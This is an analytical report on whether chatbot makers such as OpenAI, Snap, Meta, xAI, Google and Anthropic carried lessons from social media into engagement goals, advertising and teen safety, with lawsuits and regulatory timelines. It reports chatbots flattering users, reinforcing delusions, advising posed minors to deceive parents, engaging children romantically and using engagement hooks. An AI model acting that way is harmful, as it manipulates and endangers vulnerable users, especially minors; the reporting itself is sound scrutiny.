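OpenAI introduced break reminders on the day of the August post. After a long session, a box appeared asking whether this was a good time for a break, with buttons marked "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The reminders only loosely match the lesson about engagement. They also came after the HH affair and after newspapers had begun reporting on users who had lost touch with reality, so the verdict is "adopted under pressure".

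### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

GPT-5 is better evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up some usage. The new default model, released that August, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some people found it cold. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* called the reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history, although part of the anger was over OpenAI removing the older models overnight. OpenAI restored access to them within about a week. Altman admitted at the dinner that the company hadn't considered how attached some users had become to GPT-4o, but said such people were "a very small percentage".

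OpenAI's analysis later that year found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company might be understating the risk, because people prone to delusional thinking could make up 5% to 15% of the population.

OpenAI gave something up with GPT-5, at least at first, but it is less clear how well the change survived competition. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

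At about the same time, OpenAI let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky". OpenAI had already argued in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first response to the HH affair, that no single default could suit 500 million people. That is true, and many adults would resent a company deciding how warm their chatbot can be. But the people most at risk from a chatbot that behaves like a close friend may be the most likely to choose one.

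An increase of 5% is modest, and a company could achieve it without manipulating anyone. Suppose ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users opened it on three days a week on average. About 343 million people would then use it on a typical day, and OpenAI would need another 17 million to meet the goal. It could gain them by entering new markets or making the app faster. Without new users, existing users would have to open it on an average of 3.15 days a week instead of 3. Nothing in the employees' account of the memo suggests that Turley wanted to bring flattery back to meet the goal.

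Even so, a company with this goal is trying to get people to use its product more, which Altman had told the Senate OpenAI wasn't doing. OpenAI's spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, called the aim "healthy engagement" and repeated the argument that return visits show usefulness. "Claimed but not applied" is the fair verdict on return visits in 2025 if OpenAI chose HH partly for its return visits and then set a target for daily users six months later.

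No public evidence shows that OpenAI has chosen a model because it made conversations longer, and the company's August promise about time spent may be true as written. Outsiders can't confirm it without seeing the measures OpenAI uses to choose between models.

### Sora, an app with a feed

On 30 September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making short videos with AI and scrolling through other people's. This put the company in direct competition with TikTok. In its announcement, quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI said concerns about doomscrolling and addiction were "top of mind", and that it would regularly ask users about their wellbeing.

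While OpenAI was building Sora, Altman made himself use TikTok, and he deleted it after ten minutes before bed had grown to three hours on a Saturday afternoon, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026). He discussed Sora in two blog posts the week it launched, the launch announcement and *Sora update #1* (2025). In the announcement, he made an unusually testable promise that OpenAI would make significant changes if most users, looking back over the past six months, didn't feel their lives were better for having used Sora. If it couldn't fix the problem, it would close the service.

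Altman qualified this promise in the same post. He wrote that if people truly just wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", OpenAI would help them with that too, because it didn't want to be paternalistic.

According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), when Sora launched, teenagers had default limits on continuous scrolling, adults couldn't start conversations with them, and parents could choose a non-personalised feed. The ranking system was supposed to favour videos that would inspire people to make their own. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists the information the system might use, including views, likes, comments, follower counts and, unless the user objected, their ChatGPT history.

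Most of the signals on that list would be familiar to anyone who had worked on Instagram, but what the software was designed to predict from them matters more. Choosing videos that people will remix may produce a different feed from choosing videos they can't stop watching. OpenAI didn't publish how much weight it gave each signal, so nobody outside the company could tell how different Sora's feed was.

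Altman explicitly linked Sora's feed design to the harms of social media, and OpenAI used that design from the start, so the controls over the feed count as "transferred". The case for counting the limits for teenagers is weaker, because parents managed them through controls that OpenAI had just added to ChatGPT after a lawsuit. If OpenAI's main concern had been to avoid competing for attention, it would not have launched a feed at all.

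OpenAI announced Sora's closure on 24 March 2026, just under six months after the app opened. Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026) reported that by January the app had dropped out of the 100 most popular on Apple's American store. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would focus on simulating the world for robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) also described OpenAI as moving its chips and staff to other products as Anthropic and Google caught up.

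The Next Web wrote in a headline that OpenAI killed Sora for the same reason Altman deleted TikTok, but its article blames the cost of computing. OpenAI's spokesperson didn't mention the wellbeing polls or the six-month test. Here, as in Altman's testimony, OpenAI's restraint came from a shortage of chips rather than from principle. The closure is weak evidence that the company learned from social media, because almost any company would close an expensive app that was losing its audience. Closing a popular feed because its users regretted the time they spent there would have been very strong evidence.

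### Advertising arrives in ChatGPT

OpenAI said on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), came from Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who had previously run the Facebook app. The test began on 9 February for American adults using the free version or Go, a plan costing $8 a month. More expensive plans stayed free of ads. OpenAI set these rules:

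- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and carry a clear label.
- Advertisers do not see conversations, and OpenAI does not sell them users' data.
- Accounts get no ads if the user says they are under 18 or OpenAI predicts that they are.
- Ads do not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health or politics.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

The software chooses an ad by comparing what advertisers have submitted with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before. Someone researching recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Users can turn off this personalisation. Those on the free version can also refuse ads, but then they get fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

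Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had spent two years at OpenAI working on safety policies and on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the test began. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) gives the title of her *New York Times* essay: "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She was concerned that people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought it had no hidden agenda, creating "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". She didn't object to advertising in itself. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* reports that she compared OpenAI's assurances with Facebook's early promise to give users control over their data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*,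 she didn't trust OpenAI to keep its own rules.

Another concern, according to Belli, is that people tell chatbots their preferences and secrets directly, while social platforms have to infer what people want from their behaviour. A platform might guess, for example, that somebody who looks at many pictures of dogs owns a dog.

Hitzig's comparison is a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI's written policy still includes its original rules, but its advertising system has quickly become similar to those of social media platforms. By the end of August 2026, the system was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisers could use a pixel, a piece of code on their own websites that reports what people do after seeing an ad. For most campaigns, they paid per click or let software bid for the users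 most likely to buy.

Advertisers could also use "custom audiences", which on Facebook let a business show ads to a list of particular people. In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Whether it has kept that promise depends on how small an audience an advertiser can choose.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began testing ads that month in the processing time between prompts. These ads give the company a small financial reason not to shorten the wait.

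### Does advertising change the incentive?

Before ads, every message from a free user cost OpenAI money and earned nothing. Suppose each message costs 0.1 cents in computing power, so an hour of chatting with 60 messages costs 6 cents. If an ad appears beside one message in five and earns 1 cent on average, the same hour brings in 12 cents, for a profit of 6 cents. These figures are invented, but they show how advertising can give a company a financial incentive to keep free users chatting. Altman's best argument in 2023 was that OpenAI had no such incentive.

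The rule on sensitive subjects weakens this incentive, perhaps more than OpenAI intended. If the software applies the rule properly, OpenAI will earn nothing from ads during a five-hour conversation about loneliness, but may earn a good deal from two minutes about hotels in Lisbon. Charging advertisers by the click has a similar effect. So the incentive is strongest for ordinary shopping questions and weakest for the conversations that have worried psychiatrists. But Facebook's advertisers also pay largely for results, and Facebook still wanted people's time because more time gave it more chances to show an ad.

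OpenAI's ad revenue is still small. The company had over a billion weekly users in August, so its ads were earning about a dollar a year per user. Meta took in roughly $50 per daily user of its apps in 2024, nearly all of it from advertising. OpenAI's ad revenue has a lot of room to grow, and as it grows, the company will probably be more tempted to increase use.

Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, argued that children shouldn't receive targeted advertising at all. In questions published by his office, he asked OpenAI how it would keep ads away from sensitive conversations. OpenAI's rule against showing ads to minors covers anyone who tells the company they are under 18, but it works only if the company's software detects that statement. Its age prediction missed testers who had registered as 19 and then repeatedly said they were 13, so a child who did the same might still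 see ads.

OpenAI adopted its limits on minors and sensitive subjects before it showed any ads, which is a good sign. But it's unclear whether the lessons of social media led to these limits. OpenAI's announcements don't make that connection, and there are other explanations. The company was already facing lawsuits over teenagers, and few brands want to appear beside a conversation about suicide. Altman had never ruled out advertising, so OpenAI didn't break a promise by introducing it. But it did give up the difference from social media that he had cited to senators as a reason for trust.

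### What the states allege

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to gain users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Prosecutors called this a reckless pursuit of profit, according to AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for teenagers.

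The claim about engineering goes further than the evidence on HH. Employees described managers who trusted a successful test over their colleagues' doubts, which is careless but isn't the same as deliberately building a flattering chatbot to win people's trust. The states may be able to settle the point if they obtain OpenAI's files, as Kaley's lawyers obtained Meta's. The HH test results would show how much more often people came back to the flattering version, and the plans teams wrote after the October 2025 memo would show how they meant to gain another 5%.

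## Did companies that already ran social platforms do better?

OpenAI had never run a social network when it released ChatGPT, so it had to learn about them from outside. Snap, Meta, X and Google had faced years of complaints about children on their own platforms, and they already had moderators, parental controls and users' dates of birth before they had chatbots. If companies learn from their own scandals, these four should have been more careful with teenagers from the day they launched their chatbots than companies without that history.

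### Snapchat's My AI

Snap began considering a chatbot for Snapchat in January 2023 and launched it as My AI on 27 February, according to *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), the final ruling by the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). My AI ran on OpenAI's technology, and one internal document described it as an "AI best friend".

At first only subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app, could use My AI. Snap later described this as starting slowly, but the trial group was unusually young. According to figures Snap gave the regulator, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 14.5% of Snapchat's daily users in the UK in 2024, but about 35.5% of My AI's daily users during the trial.

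When Snap launched My AI, it warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything" and apologized with "sorry in advance!" Testers confirmed the warning within two weeks, and Bennet (2023), a US senator, described their results in a letter to Snap, OpenAI and three other companies. When researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl, My AI suggested how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man, and later offered romantic tips for losing her virginity. A *Washington Post* reporter posing as a 15-year-old boy said his parents wanted him to delete Snapchat, and My AI told him how to move the app to a device they wouldn't know about. Bennet noted that almost 60% of American teenagers used Snapchat.

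Six weeks after the launch, Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* announced that the chatbot would now take account of a user's date of birth, even if the user never mentioned their age. Snap already had these dates but had apparently launched the chatbot without giving it access to them, although many of the app's users were teenagers.

Snap also reported that only 0.01% of My AI's replies broke its guidelines. That figure covers all users' conversations, in which films, sport and maths were among the most common topics. It counts replies that refer to subjects such as violence, drugs or explicit sex, so it could miss advice on deceiving one's parents about a trip. By June, Snap said people had sent My AI more than 10 billion messages. At the reported rate, 10 billion replies would include a million that broke the guidelines.

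On 19 April Snap opened My AI to all its users. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, said that day that the company was "also working to establish guardrails" (Sternlicht, 2023). Snap had launched its parental tools, Family Center, the previous August, but it was still "preparing" to add My AI to them (Snap, 2023). The addition would let parents see whether and how often their teenagers used the chatbot.

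### What the UK inquiry examined

UK law requires a company to write a risk assessment before handling personal data in a way likely to endanger people's rights. Snap dated its first assessment 24 February, three days before the launch. For users aged 13 to 17, Snap rated harm as "probable", its severity as "significant" and the risk remaining after safeguards as "high". It marked this risk as accepted and listed no extra measures for teenagers.

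A company that still finds a high risk after its safeguards must consult the regulator before going ahead, which Snap hadn't done. Snap said that staff had judged the remaining risk to be medium at meetings just before the launch, and that somebody had written "high" by mistake. By this account, nobody corrected the most important entry about children for three months, and it appeared in three more versions, the last dated 26 May. The ICO noted inconsistencies in Snap's explanation but accepted it after a senior executive signed a witness statement.

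When the ICO asked informally to see the assessment, Snap declined, and the regulator had to issue a formal demand. In October 2023 the ICO warned that it might order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI. Snap produced a fifth assessment the next month, which considered teenagers separately, including the risk that they would rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. By February 2024 parents could switch the chatbot off.

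In May 2024 the ICO ruled that the new assessment complied with the law and took no enforcement action. ICO (2024) fairly credits its investigation with making Snap take "significant steps" to review the risks more thoroughly. The regulator checked Snap's paperwork to see whether the company had considered the dangers to teenagers, but it didn't test what My AI told a 13-year-old, and it expressly made no finding on whether several of Snap's conclusions were right. In a retest reported in Common Sense Media's *My AI*, reviewers using accounts modelled on underage users could still "easily" get advice like that in the earlier tests.

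### American action against Snap

In January 2025, the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (FTC, 2025) announced that the commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, had sent the Justice Department a complaint about Snap's chatbot, My AI. The commission had been checking whether Snap was obeying a 2014 settlement, and said it had found reason to believe that Snap was breaking the law or about to. It did not publish the complaint. FTC records show that three commissioners voted for the announcement and the other two were absent. Andrew Ferguson, one of the two absent commissioners, called the meeting "farcical" in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), and became the commission's chairman four days later. Snap said the complaint was "based on inaccuracies, and lacks concrete evidence", according to *The FTC is referring a complaint over Snap’s AI chatbot*.

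Utah sued Snap in June 2025. Much of the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) was blacked out at first. Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah’s Snapchat lawsuit unredacted* reports that a fuller version alleges senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless" because the company had done too little testing. The fuller version also quotes employees warning that My AI could "be tricked into saying just about anything". Snap had used those words in its own launch announcement, so they are better evidence that it launched My AI knowing about the problem than that it hid the problem.

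Utah also alleges that My AI collects users' locations even in Ghost Mode, a setting that hides a user from friends on Snapchat's map. Snap told the ICO that My AI used only the city or region, and only if the user had shared their location with the app. Both statements could be true, since Ghost Mode doesn't necessarily hide a user's location from Snap, but a 14-year-old might well not know that.

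West Virginia sued Snap on 5 November 2026. The state's attorney general said that Snap had "rushed" My AI out without adequate testing and had misled parents about private conversations, according to The Intelligencer's *W.Va. Sues Snapchat Over Child Safety Deceptions* (2026). When Utah sued, Snap told KPCW (2025) that it had no higher priority than its users' safety and had built in safety features "from the start". That claim may be arguable for Snapchat as a whole, but My AI's age signal and parental tools arrived after reporters and researchers had embarrassed the company, so both count as "adopted under pressure".

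### Meta's rules for its AI characters

Meta had ample warning of the risks to young people. Employees' messages from 2020 and 2021 show that the company knew adult strangers could contact children on Instagram, according to Fortune (2024). Senator Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about chatbots and young people on 27 September 2023, the day Meta announced AI characters for its apps. Markey cited that letter when he wrote to Zuckerberg again two years later.

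In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025) reports that the standards allowed chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. A chatbot could praise a child's attractiveness, though it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. US privacy law also uses 13 as its age line, but children do not become able to cope with a flirtatious adult at that age.

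Meta's standards ran to more than 200 pages, and legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved them. This private document was far longer than the public AI policy that Carozza and Nossel criticised as too short, but it was worse. Meta had carried over from social media the practice of writing detailed rules and having senior people approve them, and those people still approved a rule that most parents would have rejected immediately.

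Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, confirmed that the document was genuine. He said that the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them, and that its policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. If Meta's policies prohibited such role-play while its working instructions permitted romance with children, the verdict is "claimed but not applied".

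Evelyn Douek, who studies platform regulation at Stanford, told Reuters that letting a user post troubling content is different from producing it oneself. Meta's leaders may have missed that difference. Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit became public on 26 January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. DZRH's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex talking chatbots for minors* quotes one of them, a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the summary, Zuckerberg believed Meta should present the issue in terms of "choice and non-censorship" and be less restrictive than staff had proposed. Those are familiar arguments for leaving users' posts alone, but they don't fit chatbots very well, because a company that declines to build a flirtatious chatbot isn't censoring its users.

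In messages from March 2024, Meta employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the company's chatbots. One said the team had "pushed hard" for a way to turn the chatbots off, but that managers in the AI division had refused, calling it a "Mark decision", according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, warned that sexualised conversations could become a dominant use among teenagers and provoke a backlash. Zuckerberg wrote none of the disclosed messages, according to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, so they show what others understood him to have decided.

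Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry picking documents". Stone said that even those documents showed Zuckerberg telling staff to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The documents support Stone on explicit content but not on parental controls.

At the trial, New York University professor Damon McCoy presented Meta's own test results. Chatbots had failed to protect minors from sexual exploitation in nearly 70% of cases, according to *Meta largely fails to protect kids from AI chatbots*. Meta replied that, after the tests, it decided not to release the product. If so, the figure is weak evidence about the chatbots teenagers were using, and Meta deserves some credit for testing first.

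Meta limited teenagers' use of its chatbots in stages. In late August 2025, it said it was training the chatbots not to engage with teenagers on romance, self-harm or eating disorders, and it restricted which characters they could use. In October, it promised to let parents turn off their teenagers' one-to-one chats with characters. In January 2026, shortly before the New Mexico trial, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready, though they could still use its general assistant. Meta adopted all of these measures under pressure, and the parental control had been under consideration inside the company for at least 19 months before Meta promised it.

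### Grok's companions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, bought the social network X in March 2025 and added companions to its Grok app that July. The best known, Ani, is an animated young woman who plays the user's jealous girlfriend. Chatting with Ani raised an affection score, and a high enough score unlocked more revealing clothes. Apple's store listed the app as suitable from the age of 12.

When xAI acquired X, it gained a company with nearly two decades of experience running a social platform, but much of that experience had already been lost through staff cuts. X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut trust and safety staff by 30% and safety engineers by 80% after Musk took over the company, then called Twitter, in 2022.

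Grok did use some techniques from social media. Common Sense Media tested it on teenagers' accounts over the following winter and found that companions sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. Streaks, which Snapchat made famous, rewarded users for returning every day by unlocking clothes for the companions and closer relationships with them. The testers also found that Grok didn't verify ages. It could produce harmful material even in Kids Mode, so that feature is best described as "claimed but not applied".

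xAI was then answering many press inquiries with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". In January 2026, after users had got Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women and children, X said it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and restricted the image tool. Those restrictions dealt with pictures, not companions.

### Gemini for children under 13

In March 2023, Google released its chatbot, then called Bard, only to adults. It opened the chatbot to teenagers that November, with extra filters. In May 2025 it began offering the chatbot, since renamed Gemini, to children under 13 whose parents manage their accounts through Family Link, Google's parental control service. Because a parent sets up the account, Google knows the child's age without having to estimate it.

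Parents could switch Gemini off from the start, and Google would notify them when their child first used it. Google said it wouldn't use these children's conversations to train its models. But access was on by default, and a child could start without asking a parent. The campaign groups Fairplay and EPIC urged the FTC to investigate whether this met the legal requirement for parental consent.

In 2019 Google had agreed to a $170 million settlement involving that requirement, over YouTube's collection of children's data. Its caution with Gemini may reflect that experience or a wish not to break the same law again, and no public document shows which. By May 2025 it had also seen My AI's troubles and the lawsuits against Character.AI. The verdict therefore stays open, though Google's launch is the closest any of the platform companies came to "transferred".

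In September 2025 Common Sense Media rated the versions of Google's Gemini for children and teenagers "high risk". It said they seemed to be the adult chatbot with filters added, and that they could still give unsafe advice about mental health and share inappropriate material on sex and drugs. It praised Gemini, however, for telling children that it was a computer and not a friend. Google replied that it had safeguards for under-18s and consulted outside experts. It admitted that some replies hadn't worked as intended, said it had added protections, and suggested that some of the tests had involved features that children couldn't use.

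### What restraint costs Anthropic

Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, has never run a social platform. It opened its chatbot, Claude, to the American and British public in July 2023 and restricted it to adults, though new users only have to confirm that they are at least 18. By the end of 2025, Anthropic also had software to flag people who said in conversation that they were younger, and it closed accounts it confirmed belonged to minors. To find out how often this works, outsiders would need to test it with fake accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did with ChatGPT.

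The rule covers Anthropic's own app. Since June 2024, Anthropic has let other businesses build products for children on Claude, under their own names, if they add safeguards such as age checks.

In February 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI said it would test ads, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of them. It argued that even clearly separated ads would give it a reason to try to get people to spend more time with Claude and return more often, and that companies tend to expand advertising once they depend on it. It then promoted the pledge with Super Bowl commercials. Sam Altman called these dishonest and wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", although Claude has a free version. Anthropic did not rule out changing its policy, promising only to explain its reasons if it did.

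About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from business customers in 2025, so the pledge cost it little. Suppose 50 million people used the free version (an invented figure). If ads earned about $1 per user, as OpenAI's did in August 2026, Anthropic would be giving up $50 million a year. That is less than 0.4% of its revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year when it made the pledge. At Meta's $50 per user, the same audience would bring in $2.5 billion, which would be much harder to refuse.

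Anthropic loses little business by shutting out teenagers, because few of them buy software for a company, though it does give up the chance to win them over before they start work. It also had less to lose from discouraging companionship, since companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of Claude conversations in its own 2025 study.

The advertising pledge meets the definition of "transferred", because nobody forced Anthropic to make it and the company's explanation draws on the history of advertising-funded products, including social media. It is a weak case, though, because Anthropic gave up so little by making the pledge and got good publicity from it. No public evidence connects the age rule to social media, so whether that lesson transferred remains undecided. Anthropic did have some experience with social platforms, since it made Mike Krieger, one of Instagram's two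 founders, its chief product officer in May 2024, but the age rule was already ten months old by then.

### Experience or incentives?

The table measures the time to correction from each launch to the first substantial changes aimed at the problem.

| Product | Experience | Protections for minors at launch | Main income | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap's My AI, February 2023 | Snapchat since 2011 | Guidelines for replies, but no use of birth dates and no parental tool | Advertising | Six weeks to an age signal, about a year to a parental off switch |
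| Meta's AI characters, September 2023 | Facebook since 2004, Instagram since 2012 | No parental off switch | Advertising | 23 months to new rules on romance, 28 to suspending teenagers' access |
| xAI's companions, July 2025 | X, bought four months earlier | App rated 12+, no reliable age check | Subscriptions, and advertising on X | Still failing tests after six months |
| Google's Gemini for under-13s, May 2025 | YouTube since 2006 | Parent-managed accounts, filters, off switch | Advertising | Four months to added filters |
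| Anthropic's Claude, July 2023 | No platform | Adults only, on the user's word | Business customers | No comparable public failure |

Companies that already ran social platforms did not do reliably better. Google was more careful than Character.AI, which had no platform and let 13-year-olds use the same characters as adults. But Anthropic and OpenAI had no platform either. Anthropic was more careful than Meta or xAI, and OpenAI, despite its faults, blocked erotic content for everyone when it launched ChatGPT.

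Seven companies are too few to establish much. Four of them already ran social platforms and three did not. If that experience made no difference, those four would still have the four best launches by chance one time in 35. Only a perfect split like that would have been even moderately persuasive, and the actual ranking is mixed.

Other differences between the companies also make it hard to isolate the effect of experience. All four with platforms sell advertising and Anthropic doesn't, so any contrast between them and Anthropic could come from how they earn money. Google's version for children came out more than two years after My AI, when there was far more to learn from. Reporters had much more reason to pose as teenagers on Snapchat than on Claude. Courts have released internal Meta documents, while Google's and Anthropic's internal arguments about chatbots remain mostly private.

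Incentives seem to explain the pattern better. Meta and xAI were offering companions, which succeed by getting people attached to them. Anthropic was selling mainly to businesses, and Google was dealing with an age group whose data the law specifically protects. Snap may have feared falling behind. Aza Raskin, who ran the test with the 13-year-old's account, said in *Snapchat tried to make a safe AI* that Snap was "forced to implement before their competitors do". He was guessing as an outsider, but Snap did launch within two months of the first discussions, which fits his explanation.

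This explanation can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. If Snap had held My AI back, one could have said that a company that depends on advertising must protect its reputation. The source of income doesn't explain the companies' behavior either, since Character.AI sold subscriptions and Google depends on ads. The incentive has to be specific to the product, which makes Meta and Character.AI the most useful pair to compare. Meta had run social networks for nearly twenty years, while Character.AI had never run one. Yet both offered teenagers characters to get attached to, gave parents no way to turn them off, and withdrew them from teenagers only after lawsuits or public outrage.

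On this evidence, incentives probably predict how well a company did better than experience with social platforms does, but that experience did give Meta people who could foresee the trouble. Clegg predicted the use and the backlash 18 months before Reuters published the rules, and other employees asked for the parental switch that Meta eventually promised. If their messages are accurate, people at Meta had the necessary knowledge in early 2024 but couldn't make the decision.

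## How much of the change was forced by courts and regulators?

Legal pressure is the main alternative to the lessons of social media as an explanation for safer chatbots, because a lawsuit can change what a company does even if nobody there has considered those lessons. Courts and regulators rarely ordered changes directly. Italy's regulator ordered age gates for ChatGPT and Replika, but OpenAI and Character.AI made most of their changes in the United States while facing claims for damages, questions from officials or new laws.

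### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a manipulative, humanlike chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). Her lawyers treated the app as a defectively designed product, much as Kaley's lawyers did in their case against Meta and YouTube.

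Character.AI asked a federal court in Orlando to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects the public's right to receive a chatbot's words. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, writing that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She left open whether the Constitution protects chatbot output, though some commentators thought she had ruled that it doesn't. A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but this one meant that Character.AI had to prepare for a trial and hand over internal documents.

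The company settled several families' lawsuits in 2026 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*), and Garcia's case ended in October. No jury decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam, who was 16, had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and died by suicide that April. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms by getting round its safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate. If the figure of 377 is right, the classifier detected the danger but OpenAI had no system for acting on it.

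### Events and responses

The table pairs each outside event with the next notable safeguard at a company it affected.

| Outside event | Date | Next notable safeguard | Date | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI | 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter filters for under-18s and a reminder after an hour | 22 October 2024 | 0 |
| Two Texas families sue Character.AI | 9 December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | 12 December 2024 | 3 |
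| Judge Conway's ruling on speech | 21 May 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | 161 |
| The Raines sue OpenAI | 26 August 2025 | ChatGPT's parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 34 |
| Federal Trade Commission questions seven companies | 11 September 2025 | ChatGPT's parental controls | 29 September 2025 | 18 |
| California's governor signs a companion chatbot law | 13 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s | 29 October 2025 | 16 |
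| Kentucky sues Character.AI | 8 January 2026 | Crisis support and closer monitoring | 2026, day unclear | Unknown |
| Florida sues OpenAI | June 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | 18 August 2026 | 49 to 78 |
| Eight states sue OpenAI | 14 October 2026 | Tools against child sexual abuse | 16 November 2026 | 33 |

Six of the nine gaps are shorter than five weeks, but this is weaker evidence of pressure than it seems. Two safeguards appear twice, so the table contains only seven separate responses. Kentucky's row may not contain a response, because *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) dates Character.AI's crisis and monitoring measures only to earlier in 2026, so they may have come before the lawsuit.

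The 33-day gap in the last row is weak evidence that the eight states prompted the safeguard, because it addresses a different problem from the ones they mainly complained about, which were reinforced delusions and dangerous advice. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a detection tool, advice for developers and support for police investigators, and described them as building on earlier work.

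### What closeness in time can prove

The shortest gap in the table is one of the hardest to interpret, because Character.AI must have started work on its new filters before the day it was sued. Sewell had died eight months earlier, and the company may well have expected a lawsuit or a newspaper story. Pressure can therefore affect a product before the event that appears to have caused the change. Meta similarly suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters shortly before the New Mexico trial.

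By June 2025, before the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI staff were looking at how to protect vulnerable users. A week after the Raines sued, the company wrote that its planned improvements were already under way. The lawsuit may not have given OpenAI the idea for parental controls, but it may have made the company release them sooner or commit to a date.

Some short gaps will also occur by chance. Suppose that *n* outside events fall at random over two years, and that a company releases a safeguard on a day chosen without regard to any of them. The probability that at least one event happened in the preceding 34 days is approximately

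$$P = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{34}{730}\right)^n$$

The probability is 35% with the nine events in the table. Including hearings, bills and open letters could easily bring the total to 24 events, which would raise the probability to 68%. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on the day the states' trial against Meta opened in Oakland, but no public evidence connects the two.

The timing of ChatGPT's parental controls fits a company that responded much more to its own legal trouble than to anyone else's. OpenAI already had Instagram's parental tools to copy. Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI was a further warning, and the tool Character.AI gave parents in March 2025 was another example. Yet ChatGPT still had no parental controls when the Raines sued OpenAI, 308 days after Garcia's lawsuit. OpenAI introduced them 34 days later. The strange emails from users in early 2025 may already have persuaded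 OpenAI to act, and the work may simply have taken until September.

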